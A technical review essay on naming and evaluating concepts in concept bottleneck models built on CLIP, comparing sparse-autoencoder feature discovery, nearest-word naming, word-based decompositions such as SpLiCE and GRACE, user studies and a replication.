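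The weights are hard to interpret as descriptions of an image. Gong and colleagues search for the best number of phrases per image, starting at 650. Their version of CLIP has 768-dimensional embeddings, so any 768 phrases with linearly independent embeddings can reconstruct every image embedding exactly, whatever the phrases mean. In one published example, the model correctly recognises a Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog without stripes. The phrase that contributed most was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The next was "an animal with a black-tipped tail", which also contributed most to recognising a rooster in another photograph.

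In a user study, 39 volunteers rated explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the concepts were visible, described the image and had a causal link to the prediction. PCBM-ReD scored better overall than a bottleneck whose concepts a language model had proposed from the class names, though it scored worse on food. It also scored better than a version of itself without the scoring step. The study used only images that the models had classified correctly, and the volunteers never compared PCBM-ReD's phrases with nearest-word names.

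### Pictures that leave the feature off

Both pipelines choose names mainly from the images that activate a feature most, and these images often share more than one thing. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for cartons. Cats often sit in cartons, so many of the images that activate the feature most may show cats, and a model given only these images may name the feature "cat".

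To fix this, they pair each strongly activating image with the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, on which the feature's activation is below its average. For the carton feature, these would be pictures of cats without a carton. A multimodal model sees both sets and describes what is present in the first and absent from the second. De Santis and colleagues do something similar with their look-alike images, but Bouanani and colleagues measured what the second set adds. They asked for three names for each of 200 sparse autoencoder features of a CLIP model. On average, 529 of the 600 names were distinct with both sets of images, against 390 with the activating images alone. The names based on both sets also predicted the activations better for all but one of the multimodal models they tried.

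Bouanani and colleagues use the pairs a second time, to choose the best name from a list. They turn each image into a CLIP embedding of length 1 and subtract from the activating image what it shares with its partner:

v = x⁺ − γ (x⁺ · x⁻) x⁻

Here x⁺ is the activating image, x⁻ its inactive partner, and γ a number between 0 and 1. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the first for "carton" and the second for "cat". A cat in a carton might have the embedding (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to "cat", and its partner, a cat on a sofa, might have (0, 1). With γ = 1 the result is (0.6, 0), which points exactly at "carton". With γ = 0.5 it is (0.6, 0.4), which is closer to "carton" than to "cat". The method averages these results over many pairs, giving more weight to strong activations, and picks the name whose text embedding best matches the average.

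To test the names, Bouanani and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures of each one, and measured the feature's average activation on them as a share of its highest activation on real images. Their method builds on SemanticLens, which names a feature using only the images that activate it. When both methods chose from the same list of class names, the share rose from 29% with SemanticLens to 35% with theirs for standard autoencoders, and from 50% to 57% for a kind that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations. Even a good name should score below 100%, because the average is compared with the feature's activation on its single strongest image. But for standard autoencoders, which Rao and colleagues also use, even the better names produce pictures that activate the feature only about a third as strongly as that image does.

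One of these features responds to spider webs. SemanticLens called it a spider because almost all of its top images contain one. The contrastive method called it "spider_web", and one of the feature's five strongest images shows a web with no spider. Subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the similar inactive images showed other animals in the same kind of landscape. The subtraction removed so much of the animal meaning that the method chose "elephant_tree", which is a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 restored "african_elephant". Full subtraction also did badly on skin lesions, where the two sets of images were nearly identical to CLIP (cosine similarity 0.96).

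Like a change of vocabulary, all of this affects only the names, so the method would also work on the features of Discover-then-Name.

### Showing pictures and leaving the name to the reader

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) do without names in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, showing each discovered concept as the handful of image crops that fit it best. Their work first appeared in 2024, the same year as Discover-then-Name, under the title *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*. Both papers start from the question of how anyone could know in advance what a trained network has learned.

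Schrodi and colleagues find the concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which expresses each of the backbone's output vectors as a sum of shared parts in non-negative amounts, and mention sparse autoencoders as an alternative. An image's score on a concept is the cosine similarity between the backbone's output and the concept's vector. These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so all 3,000 ImageNet concepts would otherwise affect every decision. They therefore subtract a learned offset from each score, keep only the 42 highest for each image and set the rest to zero. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from these scores.

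For the prediction "tiger", for example, such an explanation shows crops of striped fur, whiskers and big cats' snouts, each with its contribution. To test whether the concepts respond to what the crops show, Schrodi and colleagues edited photographs. When they removed the blade from a picture of a saw, the score of the concept whose crops show saw blades fell from about 0.5 to about 0.25.

Readers can see from the crops when a concept combines unrelated things, which a single name would hide. Schrodi and colleagues looked at the nine best crops for each of 100 concepts and judged that 12 of the concepts were mixed in this way. But readers have to guess what the crops have in common, and can make the same mistake with a cat in a carton as a language model would. Text is also quicker to read. Schrodi and colleagues tried having GPT-4o write names from the crops, and found that many were poor,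 especially for concepts that weren't objects. They corrected these by hand, which they say isn't feasible for large numbers of concepts.

In Schrodi and colleagues' user study, people strongly preferred these explanations to those of Oikarinen and colleagues' model. But the study doesn't show whether people prefer pictures to words, because Schrodi and colleagues used another image-text model to add labels or retrieve images so that the two kinds of explanation would look alike.

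### Fitting the name or fitting the model

Mechanistic CBM trains new units on the labels instead of keeping the autoencoder's features. If GPT-4.1 had named the spider web feature "spider", for example, the 500 active images it labels might include 400 of a spider on a web and 100 of an empty web. The 500 inactive images might include 50 of a spider without a web. The labels would then mark 450 images as "spider", and the new unit would learn to detect spiders. The name would be accurate for the unit, although it was wrong for the feature. But the unit and the feature would disagree on 150 of the 1,000 images. Empty webs would activate the feature but not the unit, so the concept that the autoencoder found would no longer be in the bottleneck.

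One test by De Santis and colleagues suggests that the labels follow the name. They replaced five of the 25 reference images with pictures of a different concept to see whether GPT-4.1 would accept that concept too. It marked the named concept as present in 23.2% of pictures of the different concept, against 19.8% of ordinary pictures without the named concept, a difference that could be chance. They take this as a sign that stray images in the reference grid do little harm. If the labels follow the name, they would also follow a wrong name, but the test doesn't settle this because its names were right and only a fifth of the images were wrong.

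Merging weakens the link further, since it can combine several features into one unit. De Santis and colleagues show the top images for some features and some of the new units, but they don't measure how often a unit agrees with the feature it came from. They use the labels only to train and score the new layer, but could also have used them to test the names. If GPT-4.1 doesn't label "spider" in a fifth of the images that most activate a feature, "spider" is probably the wrong name for it.

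Whether the loss matters depends on what the explanation is for. The new units help explain the new classifier to someone who uses it, because its decisions do pass through them. They reveal less about how the original ResNet tells birds apart, because a unit fitted to labels has the same weakness as the "red head" unit of Oikarinen and colleagues. De Santis and colleagues say that they build the bottleneck "directly from a black-box model's own learned concepts", which is true of the list of names more than of the scores.

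De Santis and colleagues repeated their procedure with meaningless names such as "bird pizza". The real names did better when explanations used three to five concepts, but the meaningless ones did about as well when explanations needed ten or more to account for nearly all of a prediction. Some class information therefore also leaks through the new layer. They add that only the final layer can be inspected, so nobody can see how the model gets from the image to "black mask across eyes", or whether it does so for the right reason.

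PCBM-ReD moves further from the model, and its scoring step can hide information an auditor would want. For example, a prompt that gives background features low scores would probably reject "chinatown", a concept in Rao and colleagues' crosswalk explanation. The classifier would then receive information about the surroundings only under other names, or not at all.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, try to keep the original features and still check the names. Two of them, Sukrut Rao and Bernt Schiele, also co-wrote Discover-then-Name. They say a single pass of CLIP similarity takes little compute but is likely to miss the counterexamples that show where a concept ends. They therefore select the features before naming them. They train an ordinary classifier as a teacher, then build the bottleneck one feature at a time. Each round finds the images on which the bottleneck differs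 most from the teacher, and the parts of those images that the teacher uses and the bottleneck doesn't. It then adds the feature that best accounts for the difference. Over six image datasets, the selected set averaged 145 features, compared with thousands in the full dictionary.

Because there are so few features, Stammer and colleagues can have a language model agent name each one by experiment. The agent generates or edits images to test, for instance, whether a feature responds to colour or shape. The classifier still uses the features' own activations. The autoencoder can undergo some further training on the task, but this training pushes it to preserve the teacher's answers and doesn't involve the names. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person also check the agent's proposals, which is feasible for a few dozen names, and list verifying the names as future work.

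## The case for choosing concepts in words first

Most of the work in Mechanistic CBM and related methods is finding out what a feature means after an autoencoder has produced it. A bottleneck that starts from a list of words avoids that work because whoever writes the list decides what each concept means before any detector exists. Knab and colleagues separate deciding which concepts to use and what they mean from connecting those concepts to patterns in the data. They say starting from words suits tasks where people already know which concepts matter, while discovery suits tasks where they don't.

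### What a list settles in advance

The main argument is about coverage. A radiologist can simply put a sign of disease on a list, but an autoencoder may leave it out. Its loss rewards features that help to rebuild many images, so a sign that appears in one image in ten thousand barely lowers the reconstruction error, even if it decides the diagnosis. (Some newer methods add requested concepts to a discovered dictionary.)

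A missing word is also easier to notice when the concepts are listed in advance. When the vocabulary lacked "bridge", nearest-word naming gave the bridge features the names of cities, and an explanation would not have shown the reader that anything was wrong. If a list written in advance lacked "bridge", the model would have no bridge score, and anyone could see that by reading the list.

People can also test a concept whose meaning is fixed in advance, because they know what to label. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts of several bottlenecks with expert labels, but left out Discover-then-Name because its method makes it "impossible to prespecify the vocabulary". Researchers can still compare a discovered feature with labelled attributes afterwards, but only if the feature happens to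 correspond to one.

Where no expert is available, a language model can write a list of concepts for any set of classes in minutes. The usual objection is that the list will include things that no camera records or that CLIP can't detect. In lists that earlier work had generated for bird photographs, Debole and colleagues found "a loud, high-pitched song", "a Mohs hardness of 10" (a property of minerals) and "a trackpad or mouse", all of which had passed the filters. A person could remove these in a minute because they are in plain words.

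### Words as the dictionary

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that rebuilds a CLIP image embedding from a few dictionary vectors, as a sparse autoencoder does, but uses the text embeddings of words as the vectors. The vectors therefore don't need to be named afterwards. The method uses no autoencoder or language-model list, and it needs no training.

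The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of web images used to train many public versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues prune it until no two entries have a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also drop any phrase whose embedding is that close to the average of its two words' embeddings, since the words already cover it.

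For an image embedding z and a matrix C whose columns are the word embeddings, they want the shortest list of words that comes close enough to z:

minimise the number of non-zero weights in w, subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

Trying every combination of 15,000 words is hopeless, so they solve an easier problem with the same kind of penalty as the autoencoder's:

minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, subject to w ≥ 0

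A standard solver does this for each image separately. With λ at about 0.2 to 0.3, an image gets between 5 and 20 words.

SpLiCE's weights differ from similarity scores. Suppose a picture has the same embedding as the word "lemon", and "yellow" has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "lemon". A bottleneck that scores concepts by similarity gives this picture 1.0 for "lemon" and 0.6 for "yellow". With λ = 0.25, SpLiCE gives "lemon" a weight of 0.75 and "yellow" a weight of zero. The penalty leaves a quarter of the embedding unexplained, but "yellow" matches that remainder by only 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, and a word gets a weight only if its match exceeds λ. As with the "dog" feature that stays off for dalmatians, the missing "yellow" doesn't mean the fruit isn't yellow. Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate their decompositions, and they suspect this is because "lemon" is a shorter way of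 saying "yellow" and "fruit".

They forbid negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite; it is unclear, for example, what minus "tiger" would be. CLIP also doesn't place antonyms in opposite directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 over 71 pairs of antonyms, and 0.87 between a word and the same word preceded by "not".

CLIP keeps images and texts in different regions of its space, which is a problem when the weights must be non-negative. Two images, or two captions, have an average cosine similarity of about 0.3, while an image and a caption average about zero. Each group occupies its own cone, and a sum of vectors from a cone with non-negative weights stays inside it, so no such sum of word embeddings could reproduce an image embedding. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image embedding from every image and the average word embedding from every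 word, then rescale the results to length 1. This brings the average similarity to zero within and between the groups. To return to CLIP's space, they add the image average back. They also decomposed that average to see what they had removed, and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which would fit almost any photograph on the web.

A concept list fixed in advance can still lead to unexpected findings. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the CIFAR100 class "woman", and Bhalla and colleagues then found that at least 70 of its 600 images show women in bikinis, in underclothes or partly undressed. "Lilac flowers" led them to notice that nearly half of ImageNet's validation images of monarch butterflies contain purple flowers. This weakens the argument that "chinatown" appearing in a crosswalk explanation shows a benefit of discovery, since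 a list of 15,000 common caption words could well include it. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, replacing this vocabulary with the kind of list a language model writes made both classification and reconstruction significantly worse.

### What the words leave out

In zero-shot classification, where CLIP compares an image with the class names, embeddings rebuilt from words were nearly as accurate as the originals on several datasets. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy went from 0.67 to 0.66 on SUN397 (scenes) and from 0.90 to 0.86 on Caltech101 (objects), though it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 on VOC 2007. But the rebuilt embeddings were not close to the originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than Bhalla and colleagues got with a dictionary of 15,000 random directions.

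They believe that the missing part is "noise" without meaning, such as lighting or the angle of the camera. They didn't test this, and zero-shot accuracy couldn't show it. Write the embedding as a part made of words and a remainder r. Its score for a class name with text embedding t is then

z · t = (Cw) · t + r · t

If r is perpendicular to the class-name embeddings, the second term is zero whatever r contains, whether that is film grain or an exact feather pattern that no two-word phrase describes.

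Several results suggest that describing images in words discards useful information as well as noise. SpLiCE did worse on ImageNet, where many classes are animals without a short description, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the dictionary helped a lot, but it makes the explanation circular, because the concept "red-breasted merganser" doesn't explain why a bird was classified as one. A dictionary learned from images also did slightly better than words at finding the right picture for a caption when each image was described with more than 30 entries.

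*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. SpLiCE classified 42.9% of ImageNet images correctly, against 61.9% for CLIP, and ranked a correct caption first for 36% of Flickr30k photographs, against 67% for CLIP. Captions consist of words, so some of what SpLiCE loses is content that people do put into words. The limit on the number of words per image probably causes part of the loss. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 words, as many as the embedding has dimensions, they recovered CLIP's full ImageNet accuracy, but a list of 512 words is too long to be a readable explanation.

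A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole embedding, including the remainder r, so some of its features may represent things that no word in the vocabulary expresses. Naming these features after their nearest words would mislabel them.

### One decomposition for all images

Peirone and colleagues think SpLiCE goes wrong by solving a separate problem for each image, and by trying to reproduce an image embedding exactly from word embeddings that are arranged very differently. Their method, GRACE, trains one decomposition for all images. It first computes the cosine similarity between an image and every word in the vocabulary. A small network then uses the image's embedding to multiply each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which suppresses synonyms and weak matches. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. GRACE applies the same learned rotation to all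 the word embeddings, which preserves the angles between them, and rebuilds the image embedding as their weighted sum.

The loss requires each rebuilt embedding to be closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch, but it doesn't require an exact copy. It also requires any two rebuilt embeddings to be as similar to each other as their originals are. Another term favours short lists of words. The last term pulls images of the same category towards the same words and pushes images of different categories apart.

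This recovers part of the loss, raising ImageNet accuracy from SpLiCE's 42.9% to 48.0% and a score for how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve CLIP's own predictions from 51 to 60. Peirone and colleagues write that GRACE consistently beats both SpLiCE and EXPLAIN-R, which takes its concepts from machine-written captions, but in their results EXPLAIN-R has the higher ImageNet accuracy, at 50.8%. On a set of 102 kinds of flower that GRACE had not trained on, it reached 32%, compared with CLIP's 63%. So a better way of combining words didn't close the gap, and Peirone and colleagues say the approach is limited by concepts that are hard to describe in text.

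People also rated how similar pairs of videos were, and the similarity of GRACE's weights followed those ratings more closely than that of SpLiCE's weights, with rank correlations of 0.56 for GRACE and 0.51 for SpLiCE. However, simple classifiers predicted the activity in a video better from SpLiCE's weights, scoring 86.1 compared with 72.5 from GRACE's, though they needed about 630 concepts with SpLiCE and 28 with GRACE.

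GRACE loses some of the advantages of using words. The weight on "yellow" now depends on a trained network as well as on CLIP, and the rotation moves the word's vector from where the text encoder put it. Peirone and colleagues measured the effect of moving the vectors, using the videos and a smaller vocabulary. The correlation with human ratings was 0.54 with the original word embeddings, 0.51 with the rotation and 0.48 with an unrestricted linear map. The rotation and the linear map each raised the rate at which the model picked the right video out of five from 76% to 81%, so the rotation gave the same gain with about half the loss in correlation.

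For images, the categories in the category term are the ImageNet classes, so the term could also push class information into weights on words that have nothing to do with the class. The effect seems small on the videos, where adding the term raised the activity classifiers' score only from 72.5 to 73.3.

The choice of words still affects the result. Replacing a vocabulary drawn from ImageNet captions with one from LAION lowered accuracy on the flowers from 32% to 25%. A list of 414 concepts that GPT-5.4 wrote for the videos did fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.56 for 2,139 words from the videos' own captions. A concept chosen as a word needs no naming step, but it may still not describe the picture. One of GRACE's strongest concepts for ImageNet's oscilloscopes is "casio g", which apparently comes from a line of watches.

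### When models stand in for the experts

The remaining weakness of starting from words is the detector, which has to recognise each concept in an image. Debole and colleagues tested bottlenecks whose concepts were labelled by a model instead of an expert. They used synthetic pictures of coloured shapes (42 concepts, to decide whether a red pill is present), photographs of celebrities (39 concepts, to predict the recorded gender) and the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. Every bottleneck used the experts' list of concepts, so a weak vocabulary couldn't explain a poor result.

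The models' labels varied a great deal in accuracy. On the birds, Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text prompt, was right in 97% of the cases where it reported a concept, and found 90% of the concepts that were there. On the faces, the best labeller, the multimodal model LLaVA, was right in 69% of such cases and found 67% of the concepts. On the shapes, no labeller was right more than about a third of the time when it reported a concept, although these pictures contain only simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that synthetic images are too unlike the models' training data. CLIP's figures are inflated because Debole and colleagues fitted its yes-or-no thresholds to expert labels.

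They then trained bottlenecks on the labels and measured leakage with a new test. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, weakest first. For each number ℓ from 1 to the full list, it trains two simple classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one on the true values and one on the bottleneck's scores. The weakest concepts should say little about the class, so if the bottleneck's scores for them predict it well, they contain something extra:

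leakage = Σ max(F_scores(ℓ) − F_true(ℓ), 0) / Σ (1 − F_true(ℓ))

F is the F1 score, which measures accuracy from 0 to 1. If F is 0.2 with the true values at some ℓ and 0.6 with the bottleneck's scores, that step adds 0.4 out of a possible 0.8.

| Pictures | Source of concept labels | Class F1 | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
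| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The rows marked CLIP show results for the design of Oikarinen and colleagues. On the shapes and the faces, it classifies about as well as the bottleneck that learned from experts, but its concepts are much less accurate. The model's explanation for a correct answer is therefore often false. Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as the area under the ROC curve. Random guessing scores 0.5 on that measure, so figures as low as 0.25 are puzzling, and the scores are safer for comparing models than as absolute values.

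The low leakage measured on the birds is weak evidence that there is little leakage. The CLIP-labelled model does as well as the expert-labelled one even though its concept score is only 0.25, so its class information must come from something other than accurate concepts. The leakage test can hardly detect this, because the true attributes already identify the species and leave the bottleneck's scores little room to do better.

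Debole and colleagues chose labellers that were cheap to run, and they think larger models might do better. They also suggest asking people to label only the concepts that a model labels badly. Grounding DINO's results on birds show the value of good labels, since it was the only model labeller whose concepts came near the experts'.

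## How accurate the nearest-word names are

An autoencoder feature certainly responds to something in CLIP's embedding, but the nearest word may not describe what the feature responds to. When concepts are proposed first, the doubt is instead whether the detector finds what the word means. Rao and colleagues tested their names with human raters and labelled photographs. Byrman and colleagues repeated the work in 2025 and had less confidence in the names.

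### Fifteen features and 22 raters

Rao and colleagues sorted the 8,192 features of their ResNet-50 autoencoder by the cosine similarity between each dictionary vector and the text embedding of its name. They drew five features at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they took nine neurons (coordinates of the 1,024-dimensional CLIP embedding), three from each of three similar groups. They give the sizes of these groups as 250, 724 and 250, which is 200 too many, so the middle one is presumably 524. They named the neurons with CLIP-Dissect, an earlier tool for naming single neurons, using the same list of 20,000 words.

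For each of the 24 features, the researchers showed participants its name and a grid of twelve pictures, the four that activate it most in each of ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. Participants rated from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") whether the pictures share a concept that a person would recognise, and whether the name describes it. Anyone who saw no common concept could answer "not applicable" to the second question. Participants first saw examples of how to use the scale. A grid of yellow things named "yellow" should score high on both questions, and a grid without a theme, named "specified", should score low on the first and get "not applicable" on the second. The grids came in random order. The survey circulated internally, and 22 people answered.

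The raters found the features much more consistent than the neurons. In both groups, consistency fell as the match between unit and name got weaker, and the features with the lowest cosines often had no common concept. The raters accepted the names of most consistent features, but some had the wrong name even though their pictures clearly belonged together.

Fifteen features are few for a dictionary of this size. The middle group makes up half of the dictionary but is represented by only five. Even if the raters had accepted all five names, nearly half the names in that group could still be wrong. If only 55% were right, five random draws would all be right about one time in twenty. Averaging twenty-two opinions of each feature reduces the effect of individual taste, but adding raters would give no information about the other 8,177 features. The study covers only the ResNet-50, but Rao and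 colleagues also built bottlenecks on two other versions of CLIP.

The comparison with neurons is easier to trust because the difference was large and the raters judged both kinds of unit in the same way. But it supports the autoencoder more than the naming rule, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no good one-word name and would rate worse under any naming method. Testing nearest-word naming itself would require naming the same features in two ways, for example by nearest word and by CLIP-Dissect, and asking people which names fit better.

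Using only the strongest images makes the test easier still. A feature that is active on 1% of a million pictures is active on 10,000 of them, and the survey showed only the top four. If those four show bridges while most of the others show cranes, pylons and scaffolding, every rater would give "bridge" a 5. But the classifier multiplies even weak activations by a weight, so a reader would often see "bridge" in the explanation for a picture of a building site. The survey also can't detect the opposite error, because raters saw only pictures on which the feature was active. A "dog" feature that stays off for dalmatians would still get a perfect rating.

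The link between cosine and consistency may be the most useful result, because readers can use the cosine to spot unreliable names without extra work. Nearly a quarter of the dictionary is in the least consistent group. The final classifier is trained on activations alone, so a feature with a poorly matching name can get as large a weight as any other. Rao and colleagues show each concept's contribution in their explanations but not the cosine of its name, which would be easy to add.

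They also ran a check that doesn't depend on choosing features. They grouped the Places365 images by their activations with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and looked at a random selection of the groups. Related names appeared together, such as several farming concepts for pictures of farms. This is weak evidence that individual names are accurate. CLIP's embeddings already place farms near other farms, so the groups would probably form without an autoencoder. The farm group would also look just as sensible if the procedure had swapped the names of two farming features.

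### A test against labelled scenes

The SUN Attributes dataset contains scene photographs labeled for 102 attributes, so the names can be tested without raters. Rao and colleagues replaced their vocabulary with the 102 attribute names and gave each feature the nearest one. They dropped features that never activate and features whose cosine similarity with the chosen attribute was too low. If several features had the same attribute, they merged them into one unit and used the highest activation among them. Because the labels are yes-or-no, they used held-out images to set an activation threshold for each attribute, above which it counted as present.

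They scored the result with the Jaccard index, which compares the attributes predicted for a picture with those on its label:

Jaccard = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

TP is the number of attributes in both lists, FN the number the method missed and FP the number it added wrongly. If the label lists trees, grass, clouds and a path, and the method predicts trees, grass and a fence, then TP is 2, FN is 2 and FP is 1, which gives 2/5, or 40%. Attributes absent from both lists don't count. If they did, a method that predicted nothing would be right about most of the 102 attributes.

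| Method | Jaccard index, averaged over images |
|---|---|
| CLIP similarity between image and attribute name | 22.0 |
| Discover-then-Name features | 18.3 |
| CDM, an earlier bottleneck with proposed concepts | 15.7 |

All three scores are low. If the label and the prediction each have ten attributes and share three, the index is 3/17, or 17.6%, so an index of 18.3 corresponds to roughly three correct attributes in ten. The CDM figure comes from its developers' published results for a similar set-up, so that comparison is only approximate.

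The baseline at the top of the table uses no autoencoder. It compares the image's embedding with the text embedding of each attribute, then applies the same thresholding. Since the features are computed from the same embeddings, CLIP's weaknesses can't explain why they did worse. The embeddings contain enough information to reach 22.0, and some of it is lost in the features and their names. Someone who only wants to know what is in a picture would do better to use CLIP directly.

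It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the names. If the dictionary has no feature for an attribute, the method misses it on every image, which is a gap in coverage rather than a naming error. Merging may also hurt. Only the highest activation in a group counts, so one badly named feature that is often active can override the well-named ones. Rao and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the autoencoder to find this dataset's concepts, which is fair, since the baseline has a detector built specifically for each attribute.

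But the test also gave the features advantages that they lack in the finished bottleneck. The bottleneck keeps features with poor cosines and has no labels for setting a threshold. Its names come from 20,000 common words, whereas the test would have given a feature called "chinatown" or "vail" one of 102 attributes or dropped it. The index therefore measures how well the naming rule works with a short, suitable list, and is weak evidence of how accurate the particular words in explanations are.

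### How the list decides the name

A small example can show the effect of the vocabulary. In a three-dimensional space, the first coordinate stands for what all bridges share, the second for the type of bridge, and the third for other things about cities. A feature that responds to arch bridges has the dictionary vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a feature that responds to suspension bridges has (0.8, −0.6, 0).

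| Word | Text embedding | Cosine with the arch feature | Cosine with the suspension feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| arch bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| suspension bridge | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| prague | (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| lisbon | (0.5, −0.5, 0.71) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The same two features get different names depending on the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of single words, both are named "bridge", although the cosine between the two feature vectors is only 0.28. Adding the two phrases gives each feature its proper name. If the vocabulary has neither the phrases nor "bridge", the features are named "prague" and "lisbon".

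Rao and colleagues saw this happen with real features. They looked for pairs of features that had the same name but responded to visibly different pictures, and found one pair named for bridges and another named "tree". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, the bridge features were renamed to those phrases. When they removed "bridge" instead, the features were named after two cities. Adding "christmas tree" and "tree in field" likewise renamed the two tree features, and removing "tree" changed their names to "ornaments" and "branches".

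They count "ornaments" as a worse name, and it is incomplete for a feature that responds to Christmas trees. But unlike "tree", it distinguishes this feature from the other one. If an explanation lists "tree" twice, the reader has to guess why.

Rao and colleagues conclude that a larger vocabulary could improve the names considerably, and that users could choose a vocabulary to suit the level of detail they need. The examples only partly support this. Someone had to look at the images to know that "tree in field" was missing, and a word list is unlikely to contain that phrase by chance. Finding out which names the list lacks therefore requires checking names against images, the step that nearest-word naming skips.

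A longer list also brings in more wrong candidates. Each feature is named after the closest word in the list, so a rare word or a brand name gets chosen if it lies even slightly closer than the right word. The ideal vocabulary would contain a good name for every feature and few words that lie close to a feature by accident, but checking for either requires knowing what the features are.

The table also shows why a low cosine is ambiguous. The arch feature's best match is 0.70, 0.80 or 0.96 depending on the word list, so the cosine partly depends on the vocabulary. When a feature in the bottom group of the user study has a poor match, either no word in the list fits or the feature responds to no single thing, and a better list would help only in the first case. The raters saw no common concept in many of these features, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the features themselves.

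### Images and words in different regions

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, and researchers call the distance between these regions the modality gap. *DCBM* (2024), which builds its bottleneck from pieces of images, concludes that only concepts taken from images allow true interpretability. Discover-then-Name follows the same reasoning when it takes its concepts from image embeddings, but it then names each concept by matching it to a text embedding across the gap.

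The gap can change which word wins if some words lie further from the images than others. Suppose g is the direction that leads from the region of words to the region of images, and s, perpendicular to it, is the direction that distinguishes foggy pictures from clear ones. A feature for fog has picked up some of both, so its dictionary vector is

p = 0.6 g + 0.8 s

The word "fog" lies well on the text side, at −0.3 along g, and at 0.3 along s. The word "photo" lies nearer to the images, at 0 along g, and at only 0.1 along s, since it has little to do with fog. The scores are

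fog: 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.06

photo: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

and the feature gets the name "photo". If its vector were s alone, "fog" would win by 0.3 to 0.1. "Photo" would have the same advantage with every feature that contains some of g, so the same few words could turn up again and again.

The winning cosine also drops from 0.3 to 0.08 in this example, although the feature responds to fog in both cases. This makes it risky to compare cosines between features, as Rao and colleagues did to sort features for their user study and to decide which ones to drop from the SUN test. A feature can end up in the bottom group because its vector contains more of what distinguishes image embeddings from text embeddings.

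The size of the effect in Discover-then-Name depends on how much of g ends up in the dictionary vectors. All images share the direction g, so the autoencoder's learned vector d can absorb most of it and leave the dictionary vectors to describe differences between images. These differences may well be parallel to differences between words even when the images and words themselves are far apart, which would help explain why naming works as well as it does. But no term in the training loss rewards a clean separation of g from the dictionary vectors. SpLiCE, which represents images as combinations of words, subtracts the image average and the word average before comparing anything, and nearest-word naming has no such step.

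Another reason not to use the cosine as a grade is that it was used to choose the name. If CLIP associates airport halls with planes, "plane" will score highly for a feature that responds to such halls, and the score will repeat the error. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) object in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* that studies of named features often rely on proxies such as CLIP similarity, which fail to measure whether a description is faithful to the concept's meaning. Only the human ratings, which come from 15 features, support using the cosine as a warning.

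### What the replication found

In a reproducibility study published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Byrman and colleagues conclude that the core ideas of Discover-then-Name hold up, though not to the extent that Rao and colleagues had presented. The main problem is that many active features did not match the concepts assigned to them, which Byrman and colleagues take as a sign that the method's explanations lack faithfulness.

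They describe a failure of name accuracy. A feature with the wrong name may still be faithful to the model, but someone who reads the explanation sees only the name.

This finding and the user study, where most of the consistent features had acceptable names, can both be right because they count features differently. Rao and colleagues picked features at random within each group, regardless of how often they are active, while Byrman and colleagues describe active ones. For example, a dictionary might have 80 well-named features that are each active on 1% of images and 20 badly named features that are each active on 10%. An average image then has 0.8 well-named features active and 2 badly named ones, so 71% of the active names are wrong, although only 20% of the names in the dictionary are. Features that respond to something broad and hard to put into words, such as a style of lighting, might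 be in the second group. The proportions in the real dictionary would have to be measured, but a sample that ignores how often each feature is active can't show how often a reader will see a wrong name.

The replication also has the advantage of independence. Rao and colleagues surveyed people within their own circle about their own method, and they illustrated it with features whose names match unusually well. They acknowledge that some names are bad and list a limited vocabulary and associations learned by CLIP among the causes, so the disagreement is over how many names are bad.

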